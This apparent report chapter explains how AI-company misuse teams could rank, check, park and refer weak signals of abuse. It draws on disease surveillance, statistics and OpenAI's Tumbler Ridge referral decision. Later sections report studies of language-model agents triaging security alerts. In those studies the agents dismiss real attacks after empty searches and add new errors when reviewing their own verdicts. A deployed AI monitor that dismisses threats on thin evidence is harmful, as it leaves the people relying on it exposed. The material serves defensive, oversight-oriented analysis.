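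The weights match a standard formula that requires only a ranking of the elements. With ten elements, the one ranked *k* gets a weight of (1/*k* + 1/(*k* + 1) + … + 1/10) / 10. The most important element gets (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10) / 10 = 0.2929, and the least important gets 0.01. A misuse team could use the same method to avoid long arguments about whether a criterion should count for 15% or 20%, because its members would only have to agree on the order.

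Scoring emergence and impact separately avoids the mistake that ranked lead D above lead C, where a high probability made up for trivial harm. But each score is still a sum, which causes a similar problem. A flu virus that can't bind well to human cells will have difficulty spreading among people, however common it is in cattle. If the Texas virus gained that ability and its binding score rose from 3 to 10 with nothing else changed, its emergence score would rise only from 5.79 to 6.79, which is still "moderate". CDC tested its result by substituting the lowest and highest scores for two elements on which the experts disagreed. The rating didn't change, but the "moderate" band is so wide that the test was easy to pass.

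CDC uses the scores to decide where to spend money on preparation, and repeats the assessment as new evidence arrives. It doesn't treat a score as a forecast or as a measure of the present danger, which it rated as low. The emergence score was 0.66 higher than in the previous year's H5N1 assessment. One new finding was that the Texas virus had spread through the air to four of six ferrets, whereas earlier viruses in its group had shown no significant airborne spread.

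A misuse team could score threats in the same way before it has any cases. For a fully automated phone scam that uses cloned voices, the emergence elements might include whether current models can do each step, whether anyone has tried it, and whether someone is selling the tools. A high score would justify building a detector early but not opening an investigation, because there would be nobody to investigate yet.

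### How a few reports become a statistical alarm

Drug regulators get another kind of weak signal in the reports of suspected side effects that doctors and patients send them. They often don't know how many people took each drug, so they can't calculate how common a side effect is, but they can compare what share of each drug's reports mention it. If liver damage makes up 8% of the reports about one drug and 0.5% of those about all the others, the difference is worth investigating.

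This comparison is called the proportional reporting ratio. A misuse team could use it to check whether a behaviour is unusually common among flagged accounts that use a particular tool. Suppose 50 of a team's 2,000 flagged accounts connect through the same third-party program, and the team counts how many asked for help with cloned voices.

| | Asked about cloned voices | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
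| Uses the program | 4 | 46 | 50 |
| All others | 10 | 1,940 | 1,950 |

The share is 8% (4 of 50) among accounts that use the program and 0.513% (10 of 1,950) among the rest, a ratio of 15.6.

Stephen Evans and colleagues proposed the usual cut-offs in 2001: at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from what chance would produce, and a value of 4 or more would occur by chance about one time in 20. Here it is about 29 with the standard correction for small numbers. If the program made no difference, the team would expect 0.35 of the program's users to ask about cloned voices instead of the four it saw, and the chance of seeing four or more would be about one in 3,500.

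So four accounts out of 2,000 can justify a first look. There are several ways to misread the ratio, though.

- A team that checks 10,000 combinations of programs and behaviours, all with counts like these, should expect about three alarms this strong by chance alone.
- If three of the four accounts belong to the same person, there are only two independent cases, which is below the minimum. The team has to group accounts before it counts them.
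- One very common source can hide others. If another program added 90 more requests about cloned voices to the comparison group without changing its size, the share there would rise to 100/1,950, and the ratio would fall to 1.6.
- A high ratio doesn't show that the program causes the behaviour or that its users are dangerous. The accounts may have come to the team's attention because somebody had just reported them for voice cloning.

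When Evans and colleagues applied their cut-offs to UK reports on 15 new drugs, they got 481 alarms. About 70% were for side effects that doctors already knew about, 13% probably came from the patients' illnesses, and 17% needed more investigation. A misuse team should also expect most alarms to point to patterns it already knows. So the team can use the ratio to choose which accounts to read, but shouldn't ban accounts because of it.

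### How quickly the system works

In *The 7-1-7 target*, the health organisation Resolve to Save Lives explains its time limits for handling an outbreak. The target allows seven days to detect the outbreak, one day to notify the public health authorities and seven days to take the first actions needed in response, such as starting an investigation and testing samples.

The 7-1-7 Alliance's *How 7-1-7 adoption is shaping outbreak performance in five countries* (2026) summarises studies of more than 1,600 outbreaks in Cambodia, Liberia, South Sudan, Thailand and Zambia. No country met the target every time. In Thailand, which contributed 1,415 of the outbreaks, officials reported 95% of outbreaks of dangerous communicable diseases on time and responded on time to 99%. They did worse on vaccine-preventable diseases and never met the whole target for an outbreak in a hotel.

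The results from Zambia are the most relevant to new threats. There, 60% of outbreaks of cholera, which health workers know well, met the full target, compared with 33% of outbreaks of mpox and unfamiliar hazards. Zambia had only 35 outbreaks in the study, so the gap could be partly due to chance, but the researchers did find that low suspicion among health workers was one cause of delay. Across the five countries, the most common cause was sick people waiting to seek care.

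The 2026 Ebola outbreak shows how far an unfamiliar disease can spread before anyone identifies it. The first known patient, a health worker, fell ill on 24 April. WHO received an alert about an unknown illness on 5 May, after four health workers had died within four days, and laboratory staff identified the cause on 15 May. By then there were 246 suspected cases and 80 deaths, according to WHO (2026).

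A local laboratory ran the standard Ebola test on 20 samples, and all of them came back negative. The test had missed the Bundibugyo virus, a rarer relative of the one it looks for. The national laboratory in Kinshasa then used a broader method and confirmed the disease in eight of the samples. In Health Policy Watch's *Ebola outbreak is a deadly regional threat*, WHO's Abdi Mahamud also blamed the confusion on the many local diseases with similar symptoms, such as malaria.

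Misuse teams can make this mistake with classifiers. A classifier for known phone scams may not flag a new kind, and an investigator may find that reassuring. If the other evidence is odd, as the four deaths in four days were, the investigator should read the conversations or use a broader search.

A misuse team could also set itself 7-1-7 targets. It could measure its performance more accurately than a health ministry can, because it can often look up the date of an account's first suspicious message, while epidemiologists have to estimate when an outbreak began. If that message was sent on 3 March and the team noticed the account on 20 March, detection took 17 days. Timing detection, assignment and response separately would show whether the team needs better detectors or more investigators. As in the health studies, these figures would cover only the cases somebody found.

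### False alarms and a failed alarm

Verification should remove false alarms before they do much damage, and it often does. On 16 May 2026, a traveller who had returned to Kinshasa from the Ebola area appeared to have the disease, and WHO counted him as a confirmed case in its first statement on the emergency. WHO corrected the statement on 17 May after a second test was negative.

False alarms do damage when officials act before they know enough. In 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of swine flu, and tests showed that other soldiers had caught it. The US government vaccinated more than 40 million people. The virus never spread beyond the base, and officials stopped the campaign when some of those vaccinated developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The first reports were accurate, but officials were wrong to choose the most expensive response,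 which carried its own risks, before they had any sign that the virus was spreading beyond the base.

Automatic alarms can also drift. Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, used Americans' searches to estimate how many of them had flu. Google tested about 50 million search terms and kept 45 whose popularity matched past flu figures. With so many candidates, some will match by coincidence. The system underestimated the first wave of swine flu in 2009, which came outside the usual flu season. In the winter of 2012–13 its estimates were about twice the official figures. David Lazer and colleagues showed in 2014 that the estimates had been too high in 100 of 108 weeks, and that official figures several weeks old were a better guide to current flu levels. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

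Lazer and colleagues suspected that changes to Google's search engine were part of the problem, since new search suggestions alter what people type. News coverage probably also led healthy people to search for flu. AI companies face both problems. If a new model refuses more often, users may rephrase their requests, which changes the number of flags even though the amount of misuse stays the same. A news story about AI scams may lead thousands of curious people to ask about them. Google Flu Trends was still useful, because combining it with official figures worked better than using either alone. A misuse team should likewise check its alarms against cases that people have investigated, both regularly and whenever the model or a classifier changes.

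### The first reports from Wuhan

In late December 2019 a doctor in Wuhan, Zhang Jixian, noticed several patients with similar, unexplained pneumonia and reported the cases. On 30 December the city's health commission sent hospitals an internal notice, which leaked online. ProMED, a mailing list for outbreak reports, published the news that night. By 31 December WHO's office in China had found a public statement by the commission, and EIOS had picked up the ProMED report.

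Open-source monitoring detected the cluster within about a day of the leak. WHO asked China for verification on 1 January 2020. China replied on 3 January, later than the 24 hours the Regulations allow, and reported 44 patients. The reply confirmed that the cluster was real but didn't settle whether the disease spread between people. On 20 January, Chinese authorities announced that it did, and WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January.

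WHO could learn quickly that something was happening, but to find out how bad it was, it depended on a government that had reasons to play it down. Misuse teams also depend on others to learn how serious a threat is. A bank may not want to reveal how many customers a scam has reached, and a rival company may not want to reveal how many of its accounts took part.

### Why checking comes before severity

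Public health agencies give an illness higher priority when it has no diagnosis, since an unknown cause counts as "unusual" under Annex 2, whereas software security teams tend to drop flaws that have no score. Under the Regulations, governments should also keep WHO informed even before they have enough information to answer the four questions.

This works because checking takes little effort compared with responding. An official can ask a government whether a report is true long before anyone has to close a school or order vaccines. WHO then makes an initial risk assessment for every verified event, as its *Alert and response* sets out, and makes a more thorough one only for those that may need its help on the ground.

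Lead E clearly suits this order of work. The team's estimate of its harm ran from 1 unit to 43, and a long meeting about the right figure would waste time while nobody knows whether the method exists. An investigator could ask the partner for three examples and search stored conversations for the same wording. If nothing matches, the lead stays under watch. If several accounts match, the team will have evidence that the method exists and a much better idea of its harm. How long such a check should last depends on the arithmetic of a first look.

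Fast checks require someone to be available. PAHO runs its monitoring around the clock with trained staff, and every country must name a contact who can answer WHO at any hour. A misuse team with two investigators can't provide that coverage, but it can name one person each day to answer tips and do the quick checks, so that new leads don't wait until the big cases are finished.

### Where the comparison fails

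Misuse teams look for people who can learn how detection works and change their behavior to avoid it. A fraud crew that learns that accounts using a certain program get extra attention will switch programs. Viruses also change, and a change can defeat a test, but they can't learn about the test and respond to it. WHO can therefore publish its rules and outbreak reports without making viruses harder to find, while a misuse team that publishes its cut-offs shows the people it is looking for how to stay below them. The team also has to expect a useful alarm to get worse over time, and a fall in flags may mean that an actor has learned to avoid them.

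Public health surveillance finds most outbreaks because sick people seek help at clinics. AI misuse teams have no equivalent source of reports, since a person using a model to run a scam won't report himself and the victim usually doesn't know that AI wrote the messages. Tips from other companies partly make up for this, as WhatsApp's did with a scam centre in Cambodia.

Misuse teams also have no laboratory test to confirm a case. Scientists in Kinshasa could identify what was killing people in Ituri by testing samples for genetic material, but no test shows whether the person asking for forty bank scripts intends to rob anyone. The nearest equivalent is evidence from outside the conversation, such as a customer's complaint in which a bank recognises the script, and it may arrive months later or never. PAHO could report that 92 of its 150 events were real, but a misuse team that kept the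 same kind of record would have to mark many of its cases "unknown". It should not count a banned account as a confirmed case.

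## How far to pursue a weak signal

Intelligence agencies, software security teams and health agencies all receive signals that are too weak to rank, and they handle them differently.

| | Intelligence analysis | Vulnerability scoring | Public health surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs before ranking | A source and a claim that an analyst can grade | A catalogue number, plus a severity score or a record of attacks | An unusual report, and somebody who can confirm it |
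| Which error it prefers | No settled preference | Missing a flaw | Raising a false alarm |
| What it does with signals it can't judge yet | Grades them F6, then holds or closes them | Lists them without a score | Asks for confirmation and keeps watching |

Health agencies can tolerate false alarms because their first checks take few resources. Security teams accept some missed flaws because every fix takes work and attackers ignore most flaws. Intelligence agencies tend to raise more alarms after a missed attack and fewer after a run of false ones.

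People who monitor for disease outbreaks would rather get false alarms than miss an outbreak, but they still miss some. *Effectiveness of dynamic epidemic intelligence networks for early detection and intervention*, a meta-analysis, found that monitoring systems were good at ruling out non-events but only moderately good at catching real ones, and that many of their alerts were false.

A misuse team should borrow methods from both health and software. Reading an account's history takes a few hours, so the team can tolerate many false alarms when choosing which accounts to check. A full investigation takes days, so the team needs better evidence before starting one.

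### What a first look is worth

The *value of information* is how much learning something before a decision is likely to improve the outcome. If no possible answer would change the decision, the information is worth nothing for that purpose. Health economists use the idea to decide whether a treatment needs more research. According to NCPE, the Irish centre that assesses the value of medicines, they estimate what the remaining uncertainty is likely to cost.

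Suppose an investigator can take a four-hour first look at lead B, the account asking about a pathogen, before the team commits 40 hours to it. She reads the account's whole history and asks a biologist about its most worrying questions. Suppose this look flags 90% of real cases and 10% of false ones. Of 1,000 leads like B, 10 would be real.

| First look | Real | False | Total | Chance that the lead is real |
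|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 9 | 99 | 108 | 8.3% |
| No flag | 1 | 891 | 892 | 0.11% |

The team would go on to a full investigation 10.8% of the time, so the expected effort is 4 + 0.108 × 40 = 8.3 hours. This approach would avert an expected 0.009 × 1,000 × 0.3 = 2.7 units of harm, or 0.32 per hour. Investigating B in full without a first look would avert 3 units in 40 hours, or 0.075 per hour. Starting with a first look therefore averts a tenth less harm but takes about four-fifths less time.

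To value the first look, suppose the team's other work averts 0.1 units an hour. Forty hours of that work would avert 4 units, so without a first look the team should leave B alone. With a first look, the team averts 2.7 units and gives up 0.83 units of other work, a gain of about 1.9. A perfect check would gain 0.01 × (300 − 4) = 2.96 units, before subtracting the work given up to do the check. The team should therefore never spend more than about 30 hours finding out whether B is real.

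The same four-hour look would not help every lead.

| Lead | Chance that it is real | Harm averted per hour, investigating at once | Harm averted per hour, first look first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: romance scam | 90% | 0.045 | 0.040 |
| B: pathogen questions | 1% | 0.075 | 0.32 |
| C: AI agents attacking networks | 20% | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| D: influence network | 95% | 0.013 | 0.011 |
| E: tip about a new fraud method | 30% | 0.12 | 0.15 |

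Leads A and D are almost certainly real, so first looks at them would mostly waste four hours. Lead B rises from third place to first. Taking first looks at B, C and E, then fully investigating the leads that raise a flag, would take about 35 hours on average and avert 9.2 units. The best plan without first looks used all 100 hours and averted 9.0 units. There is about a 1% chance that all three leads raise flags, in which case the work would take 122 hours.

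### When the estimates are wrong

All these figures depend on guesses about the test and about the lead. The table changes one guess at a time for lead B.

| What changes | Chance that B is real after a flag | Expected hours | Harm averted per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.3% | 8.3 | 0.32 |
| The look flags 30% of false cases | 2.9% | 16.2 | 0.17 |
| The look catches only 60% of real cases | 5.7% | 8.2 | 0.22 |
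| The look is no better than tossing a coin | 1% | 24 | 0.06 |
| B's chance of being real is 10% | 50% | 11.2 | 2.4 |
| B's chance of being real is 0.1% | 0.9% | 8.0 | 0.034 |

A mediocre first look is still better than investigating at once, and only the coin toss is worse. The guessed 1% matters much more than the accuracy of the first look. If the true figure is 0.1%, even a flag only raises B to 0.9%, and the next 40 hours would avert 0.067 units per hour. That is less than the team's other work averts, so the flag wouldn't change the decision and the first look would be worthless. If the true figure is 10%, finding nothing only lowers the chance to 1.2%, about the team's original guess, so the investigator shouldn't close the lead.

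The first look is worth taking as long as B's chance of being real is above about 0.3%. The team therefore doesn't need to know whether the chance is 1% or 2%, but even establishing that it is above 0.3% is hard. If 200 earlier leads about pathogens all turned out to be harmless, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%. The harm is also uncertain, and if *H* is 100 instead of 1,000, a flag again isn't enough to justify the full investigation.

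The team also has to guess how good its first looks are. *Value of Information*, a LessWrong post, notes that people can't predict the results of research very well before doing any. A team could start by trying the four-hour look on old cases whose outcomes it knows, but it will have few of those for a new kind of misuse.

### Pursue, park or close

After a first look, the team should pursue a lead if the remaining hours would avert more harm than the same hours spent elsewhere. Hours already spent don't count. Suppose investigators have put 40 hours into lead C and expect to finish in another 20. Those 20 hours would avert 6 units of expected harm, or 0.3 an hour, so the team should carry on. If they find that they need another 80 hours and that the chance of a real attack is 10%, not 20%, the remaining work would avert less than 0.04 units an hour and they should stop.

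When a team stops investigating a lead, it closes the lead if it has found a harmless explanation, and parks it, leaving it open, if it has only failed to find a harmful one. For the forty quiet accounts, the team would have reason to close the lead if a training company confirmed that the accounts belonged to its staff. If the team had only searched for victims and found none, it would park the lead.

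AI agents can mistake an empty search for evidence that nothing is wrong. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested several agent designs on sorting computer-security alerts, with the agents searching the logs for evidence themselves. One design dismissed 30% of real attacks when at least one of its searches returned something, and 99% when none did. An empty search may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong thing. Most of the designs also found less evidence before dismissing an alert than before escalating it, although nobody may look at a dismissed alert again. Tsegai and colleagues argue that dismissing an alert should require stronger evidence than escalating it, and people who investigate misuse could adopt the same rule.

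Some leads are real but not worth the team's time. WHO (2012), a manual on rapid risk assessment, advises discarding a false rumour but monitoring a confirmed event that poses no immediate risk, and reassessing it as new information arrives. Lead D, the influence network with a tiny audience, fits the second case.

A parked lead needs conditions for reopening it, and these should be events that somebody could actually notice.

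| Lead | Decision | Reopen if |
|---|---|---|
| B, after a first look that found nothing | Park | The user asks how to obtain materials or equipment, or another company reports the same person |
| D | Park | A broadcaster or politician repeats one of the network's stories |
| E, if the partner has no examples | Park | A second partner reports the method, or someone advertises it |
| Forty accounts, if a training company confirms them | Close | The company turns out to be fake |

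The conditions for investigating further should be strong enough to change the decision. After a first look that finds nothing, B has a 0.11% chance of being real, and the full investigation is worthwhile only above 1.3%. An observation would have to be about 12 times more likely to come from a dangerous user than from a harmless one to justify the full investigation. One that is about three times more likely would justify another four-hour look, provided the investigator examines something new.

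Not every new signal should reopen a case. NIST used to reanalyse a software flaw whenever its record changed, but since April 2026 it has done so only when it knows that the change materially affects its analysis. This saves work, but it relies on somebody noticing the changes that matter. A misuse team can set up saved searches for most of the conditions that would reopen a case. It also needs to bring a case's scheduled review forward when new evidence arrives, which MI5 failed to do before the Manchester bombing.

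Parked leads also take time, since reviewing 200 of them by hand every month, at ten minutes each, would take about 33 hours. So each parked lead should have an expiry date, after which the team closes it unless somebody gives a reason to keep it.

### Keeping time for unfamiliar leads

Suppose investigating romance scams reliably averts 0.10 units of harm per hour. A new lead might avert 0.5 units per hour if criminals adopt the method, or 0.02 if they don't. The team thinks there is a 10% chance they will, so the new lead's expected value is 0.068 units per hour. If the team compares these averages each week, it will choose romance scams every time and never find out whether the new lead was worth more.

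Deciding how far to pursue a weak signal is an example of what statisticians call the multi-armed bandit problem. A gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts, and each pull may win money and also teaches her something about that machine. If she always plays the machine with the best record (exploiting), she may never discover a better one, but if she keeps trying them all (exploring), she wastes money on bad ones.

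How much a team should explore depends on how much later work could benefit from what it learns. Suppose an hour on scams produces 0.10 units of value and an hour on the new lead is expected to produce 0.068. Spending 20 hours on the lead then loses the team 20 × (0.10 − 0.068) = 0.64 units. If the method spreads and brings 500 more hours of similar work, each producing 0.5 units, the team gains 500 × (0.5 − 0.10) = 200 units. A 10% chance of that is an expected gain of 20 units, so the team should explore. If the method's spread would bring fewer than 16 hours of later work, the team should stay on scams.

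One well-known solution, UCB1, ranks each machine by its average payout plus a bonus of √(2 ln *n* / *k*), where *n* is the total number of pulls and *k* is the number on that machine. Payouts run from 0 to 1. After 100 pulls, the bonus is 2.1 for a machine the gambler has tried twice and 0.43 for one she has tried 50 times. A misuse team can't use the formula directly, because the formula assumes that the gambler sees every payout and that the machines never change. But the team should still give more benefit of the doubt to the kinds of leads it has investigated less.

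Tax authorities have the same problem, since a model that picks suspicious tax returns can only repeat what it has learned. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) treats US tax audits as a bandit problem in which each return is a slot machine and the payout is the extra tax an audit finds. The Internal Revenue Service conducts some random audits, which it uses to estimate unpaid tax and train its model. It picks its ordinary audits with the model but never trains the model on their results. Between 2006 and 2011 it ran roughly 13,000 to 15,000 random audits a year, and more than half led to no change. A misuse team should also expect to find nothing in most of the hours it spends exploring, and managers shouldn't judge that time by the number of bans.

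The simplest way to protect exploration is to reserve a fixed share of the team's hours for unfamiliar leads, perhaps 10%. The bandit problem gives a good argument against this. In a quiet week the team would spend those hours on curiosities, and in the week after a much more capable model comes out, 10% might be far too little. The team would also keep exploring at the same rate after it had learned what it needed to know.

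Someone always has an urgent scam to deal with, and a manager who has to argue for exploration every week will probably give up. A sensible approach is to reserve a minimum amount of time for exploration, which the team can exceed. A team with 100 hours a week might reserve 12 for first looks at three unfamiliar leads and release any unused hours for other work on Thursday. Only leads that still seem worth pursuing after the first look would compete for more time.

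### Very unlikely catastrophes

Teams have limited hours for exploration, and a few leads could take all of them if teams ranked leads by expected harm alone. Suppose an anonymous tip claims that a user is about to release a virus that will kill a billion people. At $10 million a life, that is 100 billion units of harm. If the tip has a one in 10 million chance of being true, and 40 hours of work would have a 1% chance of preventing the release, the work averts an expected 2.5 units an hour, about 20 times as much as lead E. If the chance is one in 10 billion, the tip falls to the bottom of the list. Nobody can tell those two probabilities apart, and a prankster could take over the queue by claiming more deaths.

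A weak signal of a catastrophic threat raises the problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger promises an astronomical reward to anyone who hands over their wallet. Some decision theorists think that tiny chances of enormous outcomes should dominate decisions, and airlines do spend heavily to prevent failures that happen on fewer than one flight in a million. But airlines can estimate those chances from records of many millions of flights, while a misuse team has no record from which to estimate the chance that a tip is true.

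One remedy is to ignore every lead below some probability, say one in a million. This fails when there are many such leads, because 10,000 users who each have a one in two million chance of causing a catastrophe add up to a 0.5% chance that one of them will. Another remedy is to cap *H*. That stops the prankster, but if the cap were 10,000 people, the team would treat a threat to a billion people as no worse than a threat to 10,000.

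It makes more sense to discount claims that take no effort to make. Anyone can type "a billion" as easily as "a thousand", so the larger number is little evidence of a larger threat. Evidence that would be hard to fake, such as an order for laboratory equipment, should count for much more. The four-hour look from lead B is of little use here, since a flag would raise the probability only from one in 10 million to about one in a million. The investigator needs to look for something that harmless users almost never do.

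The team can then limit the total time it spends on leads that rank high only because of a probability nobody can check. If such a lead is on the always-check list, it would be guaranteed a first look but not a full investigation. Any time limit could cause the team to miss a real catastrophe. But in the case of the 10,000 users, a better classifier for dangerous biology questions would probably reduce the danger more than 10,000 separate investigations.

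### Letting a language model take the first look

Language models can now do much of the checking. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested models on security alerts that were either real attacks or false alarms. GPT-5 classified 98 of 100 correctly, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified 96. In another set of 35 alerts, each model found four of the five real attacks.

Half of the test's 100 alerts were real attacks, which makes the test much easier than misuse work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught every real attack but flagged four of the 50 false alarms, or 8%. If only 1% of alerts were real, about 11% of the alerts it flagged would be real attacks, at the same error rates. *CORTEX* (2025) cites estimates of the share of false alarms in security work that range from 40% to nearly 99%.

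In a harder test, Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of activity on a company network and asked agents built on GPT-4.1 to sort 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from attacks. The agents used five common designs, and even the best missed 40.4% of the attacks. The simplest design, which made a few searches and then decided, did better than all the others, although one used more than six times as much computation. When agents reviewed their own decisions, one design corrected 16 mistakes and introduced 79 new ones, and another corrected 25 and introduced 132.

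The researchers then split the work among several agents. One gathers evidence and commits to a verdict, another challenges the verdict without seeing the reasoning behind it, and a third decides or asks for more evidence. This system missed 3.1% of the attacks and passed 18.4% of the alerts to people, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the ordinary designs. About 12 of the 230 alerts it passed on were false. A small open-weight model did nearly as well in the same arrangement.

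That is a large improvement, but the researchers designed the system after studying mistakes on the same alerts, and 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of website scanning. The test is weak evidence of how the system would handle an unfamiliar attack. Newer models would probably do better than GPT-4.1 in any of the designs.

A model that rarely misses a case can save work even if it raises many false alarms. In *Use of a large language model integrated within the electronic medical record*, Miranti, Keyes and colleagues (2026) used the small model GPT-4o mini to screen patients for infections after surgery. It caught every infection and wrongly flagged about 31% of the patients without one. Staff still had 66% fewer records to screen by hand.

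The best evidence on AI agents working with people comes from Microsoft. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) randomly divided 167 security analysts into three groups and gave each analyst 25 emails that employees had reported as suspicious. One group got the emails in random order with no AI help. Another saw an AI agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it judged malicious first. The third got the emails in the agent's order but didn't know that an AI had chosen it.

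Analysts with the agent's full help found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, assuming that the agent makes no mistakes and closes every email it judges harmless. Under more pessimistic assumptions, including that the agent misses a fifth of malicious emails, they found 3.1 times as many. About 83% of the gain came from sorting the queue and closing the harmless emails, and 17% from the verdicts and explanations. Bono works at Microsoft, which sells the agent.

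To test what happens when the agent is wrong, Bono also gave malicious emails false "harmless" verdicts with plausible reasons. Analysts who saw these verdicts missed 46% of the emails, compared with 17% for those who worked alone. Bono concludes that there is little point in having people check what the agent has judged harmless, because they usually agree with it. An equally reasonable conclusion is that people should check those emails without seeing the verdict first.

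### Review becomes the bottleneck

Software security has already gone through a version of this change. Valsorda (2026), who used to lead security for the Go programming language, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that the hard part is now working out which possible flaws are real, since anyone can ask a language model to find them. Ellis (2026), in *Needle problem?*, estimates that AI raised both the useful reports and the noise about tenfold. The people who sort these reports work with queues designed never to miss anything, and Ellis thinks that design is breaking down.

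Better AI doesn't necessarily make weak signals easier to assess. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data-transfer program with many billions of installations. His *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) describes how the project ended its rewards for bug reports in February 2026 because it was receiving so many worthless AI-written ones, some describing functions and crashes that didn't exist. The reports then became good, but they kept coming. Many now describe a genuine bug but wrongly call it a security flaw, and several people often report the same one. Each report takes hours or days to assess, and the better ones take longer.

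Companies can sort more of the results before anyone else has to read them. GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects, according to Wolf and Cochran (2026) in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*. In content moderation, *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) recommends that models explain their reasons and leave cases that depend on culture or unclear intent to people. Those cases take the longest, so people will review fewer cases but spend more time on each, on average.

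If AI did the first look at 1,000 leads like B without using staff time, and still caught 90% of real threats and wrongly flagged 10% of the other leads, the team would get 108 flags. At 40 hours each, they would need 4,320 hours of investigation to find nine real threats. Cutting the false-flag rate from 10% to 1% would reduce that to about 760 hours, which is still more than seven weeks' work for a team with 100 hours a week. At that point the team would gain most from having AI shorten the investigations, for example by tracing linked accounts and collecting the evidence for and against each explanation before a person reviews the case.

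## When to pass a case to the police or other authorities

A misuse team can ban an account, but it can't search a house, talk to a user's family or take away a gun. When only someone else could stop the harm, the team has to decide whether to make a *referral* (passing the case to the police or another authority). In June 2025, OpenAI considered referring a user in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, but didn't, and eight months later the user killed eight people.

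### What happened at Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI's automated system flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account, and staff reviewed it to decide whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not tell the police, because they had not found "credible and imminent planning" of violence. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described these events in a letter to Canada's AI minister two weeks after the shooting.

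According to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), Van Rootselaar had, over several days, described scenarios involving gun violence, and about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought she might carry out real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the Canadian police, but the leaders decided not to.

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. About 25 other people were injured. When her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second account after the ban, which its system for catching returning users had missed.

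The police already knew more about her than OpenAI did. They had visited her home several times over mental-health concerns and had taken guns away. The law professor Robert Diab writes in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that she had been hospitalized against her will more than once, and that the guns' lawful owner had petitioned to get them back. A referral would have told the police that she was also describing shootings to a chatbot. They might then have looked at the guns again or done nothing new.

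People involved still dispute who made the decision. Thirty lawsuits filed in September allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the company's investigators, who had recommended alerting the police. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) also reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that the investigators report to him and that the head of global affairs had no part in the decision.

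Outsiders may soon be able to judge how clear the warning was. On 3 December, a US judge ordered that the chat logs be released on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). OpenAI had fought to keep the logs sealed. It is also contesting a demand from British Columbia's privacy commissioner for documents (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*, 2026).

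### How OpenAI changed its criteria

OpenAI now accepts that a user may be dangerous without stating the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that the company had loosened its criteria this way "several months ago", with advice from mental-health, behavioural and police experts. Under the new criteria, the company would have referred Van Rootselaar's account.

The difference matters in cases like these two invented ones. One user writes that he will shoot his classmates on Friday with his father's rifle, naming a target, a time and a weapon. Another spends a week describing school shootings and mentions that there is a rifle at home. The old criteria would probably have covered only the first user, but the new ones could cover both.

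OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how a case reaches the police. Automated systems flag an account, and trained reviewers read the flagged messages together with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass the case on. A small share of cases get a deeper investigation, in which staff assess the risk using "structured criteria" that the company did not list. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations show an "imminent and credible" risk to others.

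So the risk still has to be imminent. That requirement fits poorly with the case that prompted the criticism, because in June 2025 the shooting was eight months away. Even someone who had known the date might have hesitated to call it imminent.

The test works even worse for lead B, the account asking about a pathogen, because making a biological weapon takes a long time. If a first look raises a flag, B has an 8.3% chance of being real. Even if warning the authorities averted only a tenth of the harm, the warning would be worth 0.083 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 8.3 units, or about $830,000. A team should therefore have a separate rule for weapons that could kill many people, and that rule should not require the danger to be imminent.

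O'Leary wrote only 16 days after the shooting, so OpenAI must have loosened its criteria before the shooting. If the company had then searched its earlier bans for cases that met the new criteria, it might have found Van Rootselaar's account in time. O'Leary didn't say whether anyone had done so. Diab reports that in March OpenAI promised the Canadian government that it would review past cases. Any team that lowers a threshold should review its past cases the same day, starting with those that fell just short of the old threshold.

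### Two hundred referrals without a baseline

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. In the first half of the year, governments sent it 28 emergency requests for user data, according to OpenAI's figures. The company now seems to refer dangerous users to the police far more often than it receives emergency requests.

The number of referrals is little help in judging whether OpenAI's threshold is right. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter and didn't report how many referrals led to arrests, which countries received them or how many conversations they came from. Two hundred referrals would suggest a low threshold if they came from 250 serious cases and a high one if they came from 20,000.

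OpenAI wrote that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to news reports of two cases, one about cyberstalking in Florida and the other about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. Police accused the farmer of talking to ChatGPT for two months about plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. He spent 54 days in detention and was released on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and complains that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

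The referral may have saved a child's life if the accusation is true, but if it is false, an innocent man lost nearly two months of freedom over something he typed. The case is also weak evidence about the 200 referrals, because counting back 54 days puts his arrest around 20 June, before the quarter began.

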